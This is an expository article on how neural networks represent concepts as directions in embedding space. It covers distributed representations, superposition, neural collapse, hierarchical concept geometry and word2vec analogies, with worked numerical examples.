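# Concepts as directions in neural network embeddings

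## Embeddings, directions and what compression means

An artificial neural network handles every input, whether a word, a photograph or a move in a board game, as lists of numbers. A list of two numbers can mark a point on a map, and a list of three can mark a point in a room. A list of several thousand marks a point in a space that nobody can picture but that obeys the same geometry. Researchers have often found that concepts people can name, such as gender, plural number or the sentiment of a film review, correspond to directions in these spaces. For example, going from a singular noun to its plural moves the point in roughly the same direction whichever noun it is. The claim that networks represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the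 phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025, and found that the phrase does not mean the same thing in all of them.

### Neurons, layers and activations

An artificial neuron is a small calculation that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 0.5, the output is 0.5. Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and adjusting them slightly over a great many examples to reduce the network's errors.

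Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. For a given input, each layer produces a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called the *activation* at that layer. The number of entries in the list is the vector's number of dimensions. *Embedding* is a broader term for any learned vector that represents an input.

The idea of giving meanings a position in space is older than today's neural networks. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces it to Charles Osgood and colleagues, who in 1957 rated words by how pleasant, intense and controlling they were. "Courageous" is (8.0, 5.5, 7.4) and "heartbreak" is (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). Each number has a meaning because people chose the scales. A neural network learns its numbers during training, and a single number usually has no clear interpretation.

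### From a word to a prediction

Most large language models use a design called the transformer, which processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Its first component is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. For each token in the text, the model looks up the matching row, called the *input embedding*, and typically combines it with information about the token's position. The row for "bank" is the same in a sentence about a pond as in one about a loan, so later layers have to distinguish the two meanings from context.

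Each of those layers has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, in most current models only the earlier ones. A feedforward network, made of neurons like the one above, then works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it, so the activation at any depth equals the input embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It may pass through 12 to 96 layers or more (Jurafsky and Martin).

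Elhage and colleagues also point out that if one rotated the whole residual stream and adjusted the weights to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Its individual axes therefore have no special status, and there is no reason to expect a concept to lie along a single axis rather than along a direction that combines several.

At the end, the model has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies each entry of the last activation by the matching entry of a token's vector and adds up the products to get that token's score, called a logit. Suppose the text so far is "Thanks for all the", the last activation is (2, 1), and the vectors for "fish", "help" and "seven" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The logits are 2, 1 and −2. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each one and dividing each result by their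 total: 72% for "fish", 27% for "help" and 1% for "seven".

### Measuring with vectors

Multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the products gives their *dot product*. A neuron computes the dot product of its inputs and its weights, then adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function. A later layer can therefore read whatever lies along a direction in a single step, which is part of the reason to expect networks to use directions.

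For example, Jurafsky and Martin take a snippet of text around each of four words and count how often "a", "computer" and "pie" occur in it. The vector for "cherry" is (1, 0, 1), for "strawberry" (0, 0, 2), for "digital" (0, 1, 0) and for "information" (1, 1, 0). The dot product of "cherry" and "strawberry" is 0 + 0 + 2 = 2. The dot product of "cherry" and "digital" is 0, so those two vectors are at right angles.

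Long vectors produce large dot products whatever their direction, and frequent words tend to have long vectors. *Cosine similarity* removes this effect by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. "Cherry" has length 1.41 and "strawberry" 2, so their cosine similarity is 2 / (1.41 × 2), or about 0.71. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin use counts from Wikipedia for "pie", "data" and "computer", and get a cosine similarity of 0.996 between "information" and "digital" and 0.018 between "information" and "cherry".

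*Projection* measures how far a vector reaches along a chosen direction. Take the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the vector (2, 1). Their dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the vector reaches 2 units along the direction, to the point (1.2, 1.6). The remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is at right angles to the direction and doesn't affect the result. A different vector, (0.4, 2.2), also projects to 2.

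A *subspace* is the flat region you can reach by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. A single direction spans a line. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span a plane, like the floor of a room, which contains (2, 5, 0) but not (2, 5, 1).

*Principal component analysis*, or PCA, picks a subspace to fit the data. It subtracts the average from every point, finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. Take the four points (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3), whose average is already zero. They spread most along the diagonal (1, 1), which accounts for 80% of their variance, so a single number per point, its position along that diagonal, preserves most of the variance. But (3, 1) and (1, 3) get the same number, so a concept that depends on the difference between them would be lost. This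 can happen because PCA chooses directions by spread and uses no labels. It can still be revealing on real models. When Elhage and colleagues applied it to the token embeddings of models with wide residual streams, a fairly small fraction of the dimensions held most of the spread.

### One unit or a pattern over many

The most direct way for a network to represent concepts is to reserve one unit for each, such as one for chimpanzees, another for gorillas and another for onions. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation, and it is attractive to anyone trying to understand the network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe how convenient it would be if each neuron in an image classifier responded to one visual feature, such as the colour red.

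The alternative is a distributed representation, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network learning that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the weights leading out of the units active for chimpanzees. If the gorilla pattern shares many of those units, the network's response to gorillas also changes, so it generalises without a separate mechanism. With one unit per animal, changing the chimpanzee's weights would not affect the response to gorillas. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training moves the onion fact from the units that all apes share to those that distinguish chimpanzees.

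The overlap causes interference between unrelated items, since learning about one disturbs the other. A network that uses the same units for chimpanzees and for onions also has trouble representing both at once, so Hinton and colleagues use separate groups of units for the one who likes and the thing liked in a fact such as "chimpanzees like onions".

### What "a concept is a direction" can mean

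A pattern spread over many units need not have a simple geometry, so the claim that concepts are directions is more specific. People use it to mean three different things, which four made-up word vectors are enough to distinguish: "man" at (1, 1), "woman" at (1, 3), "king" at (4, 1) and "queen" at (4, 3).

The direction can be a *shift between inputs*. Going from "man" to "woman" adds (0, 2), and so does going from "king" to "queen". Here the concept is the shift, and the important claim is that it stays the same when the starting word changes.

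A direction can also be a *readout*. Projecting each vector onto (0, 1) gives 1 for the two male words and 3 for the two female words, so a cut-off at 2 separates them without error. A readout can also be graded. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a furriness direction, along which some inputs score higher than others.

A direction can also be a *component in a sum*. "Queen" is then the sum of a starting vector (1, 1), (3, 0) for royal, and (0, 2) for female. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the hypothesis this way, with the activation as the sum of one vector for each concept present. This is the strongest of the three interpretations because it describes how the whole activation is put together, not just one property of it.

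All three hold in this toy example, so they are easy to confuse. If "queen" moves to (7, 3), the readout works as well as before. But the step from "king" to "queen" is now (3, 2), whose cosine similarity with the step from "man" to "woman" is only 0.55, and the sum no longer gives the right point. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes these notions because a classifier that separates two groups perfectly does not guarantee a consistent direction for moving between them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that even where the sum does hold, the best vector for reading a concept out can differ from the vector that the concept contributes.

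### Three senses of compression

Directions are interesting largely because they promise economy, and there too one word covers several things.

The simplest kind of compression reduces each example to one number. Projecting ten thousand film reviews onto a sentiment direction gives each review a position on a scale from hostile to warm, and discards information about the film, the length and the reviewer's style. This compresses the researcher's description of the reviews, but the network still holds the full activation for each one and may be using any part of it. A good one-number summary of sentiment therefore reveals little about how the network stores everything else.

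A network can save more dimensions by representing combinations through their shared attributes. If drawings vary in ten yes-or-no attributes, such as large or small, red or blue, and striped or plain, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible drawings. Giving each combination its own axis takes 1,024 dimensions. A network needs only ten if it gives each attribute a direction and represents a drawing as the sum of the directions for the attributes it has.

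How the two schemes relate drawings to each other matters more than the saving in dimensions. With one axis per combination, any two different drawings are at right angles, so a large red striped drawing is no closer to a small red striped one than to a drawing that shares nothing with it. The other nine attributes can be set in 512 ways, so there are 512 possible changes from small to large. These are all the same vector in the ten-dimensional scheme, but in the 1,024-dimensional scheme they are 512 vectors at right angles to each other, so what a network learns about size from one pair of drawings does not carry over to the others.

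A classifier can still read size perfectly in both schemes. In the larger one, it only has to put a weight of 1 on the 512 axes that belong to large drawings and 0 on the rest. Similarly, Olah (2023) notes in *Distributed Representations* that a classifier could detect "red" in a network with one neuron for each pairing of colour and shape, although it would be odd to say that network has a feature for red. Finding out whether a network has compressed combinations into attributes therefore requires comparing an attribute's direction across contexts, since a classifier can succeed either way.

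However, as Olah notes, the wasteful scheme can represent a red circle and a blue square together without mixing up which colour belongs to which shape. It also lets a neuron in the next layer respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles, which no weighted sum of separate colour and shape attributes can achieve. A network that needs such distinctions has a reason to represent some combinations directly instead of splitting them into attributes.

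Finally, *a space can hold more directions than it has dimensions* if they do not have to be exactly at right angles. This arrangement is called superposition. For example, three directions fit in a two-dimensional plane at 120 degrees to one another. Reading one of them picks up some interference from the other two, but this does little harm if only one is active at a time.

Olah argues that this last way of saving space competes with the sharing of attributes. Ten on-off neurons have 1,024 states, and ten on-off attributes that can occur in any combination use all of them. A network could instead assign the states to 1,024 unrelated objects, but then a weighted sum of the neurons could no longer pick out most of the properties those objects share. Networks can do some of both because most concepts are absent from most inputs. A sentence is rarely about both chimpanzees and tax law, for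 example, and combinations that rarely occur leave room for more directions.

So evidence for one kind of economy is not evidence for the others, and evidence about one concept may not apply to the next. Sentiment might have a direction that works in every kind of text while the months of the year do not fit on a line. Lee and colleagues argue that the answer can also depend on the model, the layer, the exact definition of the concept and the data used to test it, and that there is no definite answer to whether the linear representation hypothesis is true in general. Researchers can instead determine which of these senses holds for which concepts.

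## How networks arrange categories, from 1986

In the toy examples so far, a person chose the attributes and gave each one a direction. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, tested whether a network that starts with no attributes would form useful ones by learning from bare facts.

### The family-tree network

Hinton drew up two family trees of 12 people each, one English and one Italian. They have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. The trees yield 104 facts, using 12 relationships such as father, aunt and nephew. Given a person and a relationship, the network has to turn on the output units for the people who complete the fact. For Colin and "aunt", those are the units for Colin's two aunts. Each person has a separate input unit, so the input contains no information about which people are alike.

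The signal for the person then passes through a layer of only six units, too few for each of the 24 people to have one. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, the network got all 100 right, and Hinton could see from the weights how the six units grouped people. One mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another tracked generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. Generation and branch were not given in the training facts, but both help to predict who is whose aunt. Most of the units ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar activations, and what the network learned about one tree tended to carry over to the other.

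None of the six units encoded a person's sex, which is among the first things a human observer would note. Hinton's explanation is that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer. An aunt is a woman regardless of whose aunt she is, so knowing the first person's sex doesn't help identify her. One of the six units that encoded relationships did track the sex of the answer. The network therefore learned attributes that made the facts easier to predict, which need not be the ones people would list.

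Hinton trained the network twice, from different random weights, and tested it on the four facts left out of training. One version got all four right and the other got three. The test was small, but the results are hard to explain without shared attributes. During training, the person in each test fact had appeared only with other answers, so a method based on which people occur together would have favoured wrong answers.

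### Broad distinctions come first

The family-tree network showed that attributes can emerge, but gave no rule for which ones emerge or when. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives one for a simpler kind of network. This network is linear, meaning its neurons apply no nonlinear function, and has one hidden layer. It starts from small random weights and learns to predict an item's properties. The table below slightly extends the paper's example of four living things.

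| | grows | moves | has roots | flies | swims | has bark | has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a method closely related to PCA, splits such a table into patterns. Each pattern links a contrast between items to the properties that go with it, and has a strength called its singular value.

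The contrast between animals and plants assigns +1 to the canary and the salmon and −1 to the oak and the rose. Adding up each column with those signs gives 0 for "grows", 2 for "moves", −2 for "has roots", 1 each for "flies" and "swims", and −1 each for "has bark" and "has petals". The squares of these sums total 12. Dividing by 4, the squared length of the contrast (1, 1, −1, −1), gives 3, and the square root of 3 is the strength, 1.73. For the canary against the salmon, only the sums for "flies" and "swims" differ from zero, and the same steps give a strength of 1, as they do for the oak against the rose. The pattern that treats all four items alike has a strength of 2.65.

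Saxe and colleagues proved that the time the network takes to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's strength. Broader patterns are stronger because they involve more items and properties, so the network first learns what all four items share, then animal versus plant, and then bird versus fish and tree versus flower.

This order produces temporary mistakes. The first pattern adds 0.25 to the prediction that a salmon flies, because one of the four items flies, and the second adds another 0.25, because that item is an animal. The prediction rises to 0.5, then drops to the correct 0 when the network learns the bird–fish pattern. Saxe and colleagues compare this to how children sometimes believe things nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones.

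These illusions depend on the network's depth as well as the data. A linear network without a hidden layer can represent the same predictions, but it learns all the patterns at about the same time and never develops the illusions.

Each pattern becomes an axis in the hidden layer. The contrast is scaled to length 1, and an item's coordinate on the axis is its entry in the scaled contrast times the square root of the pattern's strength. After training, the canary is at (0.81, 0.66, 0.71, 0), the salmon at (0.81, 0.66, −0.71, 0), the oak at (0.81, −0.66, 0, 0.71) and the rose at (0.81, −0.66, 0, −0.71). The second coordinate separates the animals from the plants. The theory fixes this layout only up to a rotation, so the animal–plant axis is a direction that will usually combine several units, whereas a single unit represented generation in Hinton's network.

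People reliably judge a sparrow to be a more typical bird than a penguin. Saxe and colleagues define typicality as an item's position along the category's axis, with the most typical birds furthest out. They also calculate when a category is too weak to get an axis. Suppose a category's members tend to share some features, in a large table of items and features that is otherwise noise. The network learns the category only if the number of members times the number of shared features, divided by the square root of the table's size (items times features) and multiplied by a signal-to-noise ratio, is greater than 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a ratio of 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 features scores 1.26, just above the threshold.

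Large nonlinear classifiers also learn broad categories first. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) followed several image classifiers as they trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used WordNet, a database that links words by "is a" relations, to check whether wrong answers fell in the right broad category. Accuracy on broad categories came close to its maximum in the early epochs (passes through the training images), while accuracy on individual classes was still rising. Because broad categories are easier to guess, they also tested random groups of classes, matched in size to the broad categories. After correction for guessing, accuracy on the random groups rose no faster than accuracy on individual classes.

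### Neural collapse

An image classifier usually learns from much less informative targets than the network that learned about canaries. Each training picture has one label, and the label "canary" has no more in common with "salmon" than with "oak". In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho examined what happens when training continues after the network classifies almost every training image correctly. They trained 480 networks, using three architectures and seven image datasets with equal numbers of images per class.

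In the last layer before the output, the activations for all training images of a class converged towards their mean. Measured from the average of all classes, the class means approached equal lengths and were separated by equal angles, as wide as possible. The output weights for each class lined up with its mean, and the network effectively chose the class whose mean was nearest. Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse.

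The angle can be calculated from *K* vectors of length 1 that point from the common centre to the class means. Because they start at the centre, they add up to zero, so the dot product of their sum with itself is also zero. That dot product consists of *K* ones, from each vector with itself, and *K*(*K* − 1) copies of the cosine *c* between different vectors. So *K* + *K*(*K* − 1)*c* = 0, and *c* = −1/(*K* − 1). With three classes, the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees. With four, the cosine is −1/3, the angle is about 109.5 degrees, and the means lie at the corners of a tetrahedron. With 1,000 classes, the cosine is about −0.001, so any two means are almost at right angles.

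If the four classes are canary, salmon, oak and rose, the canary is exactly as far from the salmon as from the oak after collapse. The step from oak to canary and the step from rose to salmon both turn a plant into an animal. The cosine similarity between these steps is 0.27 in the linear network that learned properties, but 0 after collapse, because their dot product is −1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3. Giving each class its own axis and then subtracting the average produces exactly this arrangement, so collapse in a classifier corresponds to the wasteful scheme with one axis per drawing.

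Training with labels that treat all classes as unrelated can therefore erase attributes that the classes share. Malashin and colleagues observed this on ImageNet, where relations between classes that matched those in WordNet appeared in the last layer early in training and disappeared in the final phase.

Collapse erases less than the averages suggest. The variation within a class becomes very small compared with the distances between classes, but what remains can be highly organised. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes in a set of small photographs into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. A network trained on the five merged labels formed five clusters, as the theory predicts, but each cluster contained two smaller ones. The researchers used an algorithm to split each cluster in two, then trained a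 linear classifier on the result. The classifier recognised the original ten classes in new images with 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 epochs of training.

Papyan and colleagues also reported that test accuracy improved as collapse progressed, and they considered the geometry beneficial. Later researchers disputed this. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes settings in which networks with more collapse on the training data did worse on test data and on new tasks. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) had already linked stronger class separation to features that are less useful for other tasks, as one would expect if greater separation weakens the representation of attributes that classes share.

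Neural collapse is the best possible solution for the standard training objective with balanced classes, but ordinary training does not guarantee it, as *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) found that whether it occurs depends on the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Súkeník and colleagues, whose work *CÆNL* (2026) summarises, found that in theoretical models of several layers at once, the best solution sometimes uses fewer dimensions than collapse would. For certain ResNets and transformers, the same group proved that the optimum approaches collapse as the number of layers grows.

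### Hierarchies from text

Full collapse is impossible across a language model's vocabulary because spacing *K* classes equally takes *K* − 1 dimensions. Google's Gemma 2B, for example, has about 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions. Unlike class labels, text also contains information about which words are related, since related words tend to appear near each other.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, showed that this tendency is enough to produce a hierarchy. They found that how often two words occur together falls roughly exponentially with their distance in WordNet. They then proved that when the words form a regular branching tree, the first principal component of embeddings built from such counts depends only on how general a word is. The second component splits the tree into its two main branches, and later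 ones split the smaller branches. For a tree of organisms, the second component separates plants from animals, and the third and fourth separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Saxe and colleagues found the same order, but theirs ranks directions by when the network learns them, while this one ranks them by how much the embeddings vary along them.

The prediction held for many 15-word trees in word2vec, a method that learns word embeddings from co-occurrence, and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. Gemma's vectors matched the predicted directions far better than they did after random relabelling. The same model of word counts also reproduced a pattern that Kiho Park and colleagues had found in Gemma, in which the step from a category to a subcategory is nearly at right angles to the category's own vector. So a tidy hierarchy in the embeddings doesn't prove that a network has a special mechanism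 for reasoning about categories. The theory doesn't cover how transformers train or how they use context to handle ambiguous words.

### Typicality and the price of compression

People's categories are a more demanding standard than a tree because they have fuzzy edges and some members that fit better than others. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with data from classic psychology studies by Eleanor Rosch (1973, 1975) and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978). People in those studies rated how well items such as "robin" or "chair" fit a category, and the combined data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. Most of the models were decoders such as Llama, which predict the next token, and a few were encoders such as BERT, which use the text on both sides of a word.

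Shani and colleagues used an algorithm to group each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there are human categories, then scored the overlap between the two on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Scores averaged about 0.45 for input embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times its size. In OLMo-7B, which has public snapshots from throughout its training, the score rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps and improved slowly after that.

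The embeddings captured typicality much less well. The researchers took the cosine similarity between each item's embedding and that of its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated it with the human ratings. The correlation was below 0.15 for most decoders and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that separated categories best also tended to correlate less with typicality than the input embeddings did. That resembles a mild form of neural collapse, in which differences within a category fade as the categories move apart. However, using Saxe and colleagues' definition of typicality, the position along an axis that separates birds from other things, could give a different result on the same embeddings.

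Shani and colleagues measure the trade-off between compression and meaning by adding two quantities, complexity and distortion, where a lower total is better. Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's cluster gives about which item it is. For *N* items in clusters of size *n*, it equals log₂ *N* minus the average of log₂ *n* over all items. Four items in two pairs have a complexity of 2 − 1 = 1 bit, and four items in a single cluster have a complexity of 0 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance from an item to the centre of its cluster. In the hidden-layer coordinates given earlier, pairing canary with salmon and oak with rose has a distortion of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Pairing canary with oak and salmon with rose also has a complexity of 1 bit but has a distortion of 0.68, for a total of 1.68, so the first grouping is better.

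By this measure, the models' clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that are more useful for flexible reasoning. But the comparison favors the models, because k-means, the algorithm that formed their clusters, works by reducing distortion, which is half of the score. The human categories were also scored in the models' embedding spaces, because there are no human embeddings. Their worse scores show that people don't divide words into the tightest clusters in those spaces, but not that human minds compress less. The first two results, that models match human category boundaries well but typicality poorly, don't depend on this measure.

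### One hierarchy or many

Clusters show that a model places birds near other birds, but not whether it represents "is a kind of" or "is part of" the same way in every subject. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The study used hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and kept only facts that the models had already learned.

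For each level of each hierarchy, they used a linear map to approximate the model's computation from the activation for a child, such as Osaka, to the activation for its parent, Japan. Running the map backwards from the parent gives a direction for "part of Japan". They assigned each new item to the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the item's activation. The test items came from branches that were not used to fit the maps. For example, they fitted the maps for places on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa.

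In Llama 3.1 8B, this method found the right parent for 93% of organisations, 89% of people, 72% of organisms, 68% of places and 52% of research topics. An ordinary linear classifier did worse in every domain, even though its training set included some of the test data. The method's answers at different levels sometimes conflicted. For example, it correctly classed the dolphin as a cetacean but, at the next level up, as a fish.

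The researchers also used the directions to steer the models. In the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France from the activation for "Paris" and added the one for Germany, and counted a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France". This worked in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the domain. Directions that classified well did not always steer well. On organisms, the directions for Qwen3 14B classified 80% of items correctly but steered only 12% successfully, while those for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B classified 90% correctly and steered 65% successfully.

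Both scores were highest when the maps used about 150 to 250 of the models' 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions, which is a small subspace but far more than one direction. When Sakata and colleagues fitted a map on one domain and applied it to another, classification often still worked reasonably well, but steering became much less effective and almost never succeeded for some pairs of domains. The subspaces also overlapped less between domains than within them. So a model can handle places and people equally well while using largely different directions for the two hierarchies.

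The points within those subspaces may still be arranged similarly. Sakata and colleagues compared the domains using a topological technique that records how clusters and loops appear in a cloud of points at increasing scales. The average distance between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. Part of that gap may come from the method, because the hierarchical points were concept directions that had been passed through the fitted maps and averaged, while the nouns were raw activations.

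## Word vectors and analogies, from 2013

The idea that a relation such as "is part of" or "is the plural of" corresponds to a direction became popular through experiments with word embeddings. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) studied a recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The network had been trained on 320 million words of broadcast news to predict the next word, and its input layer contained one vector for each word. The difference between the vectors for "apple" and "apples" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "car" and "cars". Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a vector very close to the one for "queen".

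If the two steps match exactly, the four words form a parallelogram. David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed a similar model of human analogies in 1973, using positions derived from people's judgments. The new finding was that a network could learn such positions from raw text, without training on analogies.

To measure this, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,000 grammatical questions such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" For this example, they computed "saw" − "see" + "return" and chose the word from an 82,000-word vocabulary whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. Accuracy with their best vectors was 39.6% overall, 62% on verbs and 24% on adjectives. Latent semantic analysis, an older method that applies singular value decomposition to word counts, reached at most 16.5%.

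### How word2vec and GloVe learn

Later in 2013, a group at Google released word2vec, which learns word vectors without a full language model. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) removed the nonlinear hidden layer that made earlier networks slow. In one version, skip-gram, the model uses each word to predict the words around it. In the other, CBOW, it predicts the middle word from the average of the surrounding words' vectors.

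Predicting one word out of a million still takes a lot of computation, so *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) replaced the task with negative sampling, in which the model learns to distinguish a word's real neighbours from random words. Each word has two vectors, one for when it is the current word and one for when it is a neighbour. When "Paris" occurs near "France", training increases the dot product of the current-word vector for "Paris" and the neighbour vector for "France". It then draws between 2 and 20 random words, such as "piano", and decreases the dot products of their neighbour vectors with the same "Paris" vector. Training also skips many occurrences of words like "the", which provide little information about their neighbours because they appear near almost every word.

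GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning introduced in 2014, counts how often each pair of words occurs together across the whole text. It then fits word vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, approximates the logarithm of that count.

The Google group also wrote a larger test of 19,544 questions in 14 categories, on which skip-gram vectors with 1,000 dimensions scored 65.6%. "Paris" − "France" + "Italy" gave "Rome", and "Cu" − "copper" + "gold" gave "Au". But "Cu" − "copper" + "uranium" gave "plutonium" instead of "U", and "sushi" − "Japan" + "France" gave "tapas".

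### The table behind the vectors

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, derived the dot products that are optimal for skip-gram training. Suppose two words occur together *n* times in a text, but would only *m* times if the text were shuffled. If training draws *k* random words as negative examples for every real neighbour, the pair also appears about *km* times as a negative example.

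Let *x* be the pair's dot product. The model estimates the probability that the pair is real as σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), and the probability that it is random as σ(−*x*). Each real example pushes *x* up with a force of σ(−*x*), and each random one pushes it down with a force of σ(*x*). These balance when *n*σ(−*x*) = *km*σ(*x*). Since σ(*x*)/σ(−*x*) = *e*^*x*, it follows that *e*^*x* = *n*/(*km*), and therefore

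*x* = log(*n*/*m*) − log *k*.

The term log(*n*/*m*) is the *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, of the two words. For example, if "ice" occurs in 1,000 of a text's million word pairs and "cold" in 2,000, then 2 pairs would be expected to contain both by chance. If 40 actually do, the ratio is 20 and the PMI is 3.0. With five negative examples per neighbour, the ideal dot product is 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4.

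Word2vec approximately factors a large table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) values by finding low-dimensional vectors whose dot products approximate the entries. The fit can't be exact, because Levy and Goldberg's table had 189,533 rows and columns, while word vectors usually have a few hundred dimensions. The result therefore depends on how heavily the method penalizes each error. A pair of words that never occur together has a PMI of minus infinity, and fitting very negative entries wastes capacity on rare pairs.

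*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact solution for a close approximation of word2vec. The approximation simplifies the training objective for small dot products, gives each word one vector instead of two, and weights word pairs in a way that makes the problem solvable. The simplified model factors a table whose entries are 2(*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1), where *r* is the ratio of a pair's actual co-occurrence to the co-occurrence expected by chance. Entries stay between −2 and 2, with 0 for pairs that co-occur as often as expected by chance and 1.8 for "ice" and "cold".

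The model learns this table's patterns one at a time, strongest first, like the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, until it has used all its dimensions. On Wikipedia, the first three patterns corresponded to personal names, government and geography. Karkada and colleagues also computed 200-dimensional vectors directly from the table, without training. These vectors solved 66.3% of the Google analogies, compared with 68.0% for word2vec and 8.4% for vectors from a least-squares fit to the PMI table. Pair counts can therefore account for nearly all of word2vec's success on analogies.

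### Why parallelograms follow

The word "he" is more common near "king" than near "queen", and more common near "man" than near "woman". If the ratio is about the same for both pairs, and the same holds for every other word in place of "he", the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" should match the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, showed how this could arise. In their model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, and each attribute multiplies the co-occurrence ratio by its own factor, regardless of the other attributes.

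In a hypothetical example with four equally common words and two attributes, sharing a sex multiplies the ratio by 1.2 and differing in sex multiplies it by 0.8. The corresponding factors for royalty are 1.5 and 0.5. "Man" and "queen" differ in both attributes, so their ratio is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| woman | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
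| king | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| queen | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Taking logarithms turns these products into sums. Let *s* be −1 for male and +1 for female, and let *t* be −1 for commoners and +1 for royals. For two words with attributes (*s*, *t*) and (*s*′, *t*′), the logarithm of the ratio is exactly a constant plus one term per attribute:

−0.164 + 0.203*ss*′ + 0.549*tt*′.

The constant is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect the steps between words. The other two terms can be written as a dot product if each word has the coordinates (0.45*s*, 0.74*t*), where 0.45 and 0.74 are the square roots of 0.203 and 0.549. That puts "man" at (−0.45, −0.74), "woman" at (0.45, −0.74), "king" at (−0.45, 0.74) and "queen" at (0.45, 0.74). "King" − "man" + "woman" is then (0.45, 0.74), which is exactly "queen".

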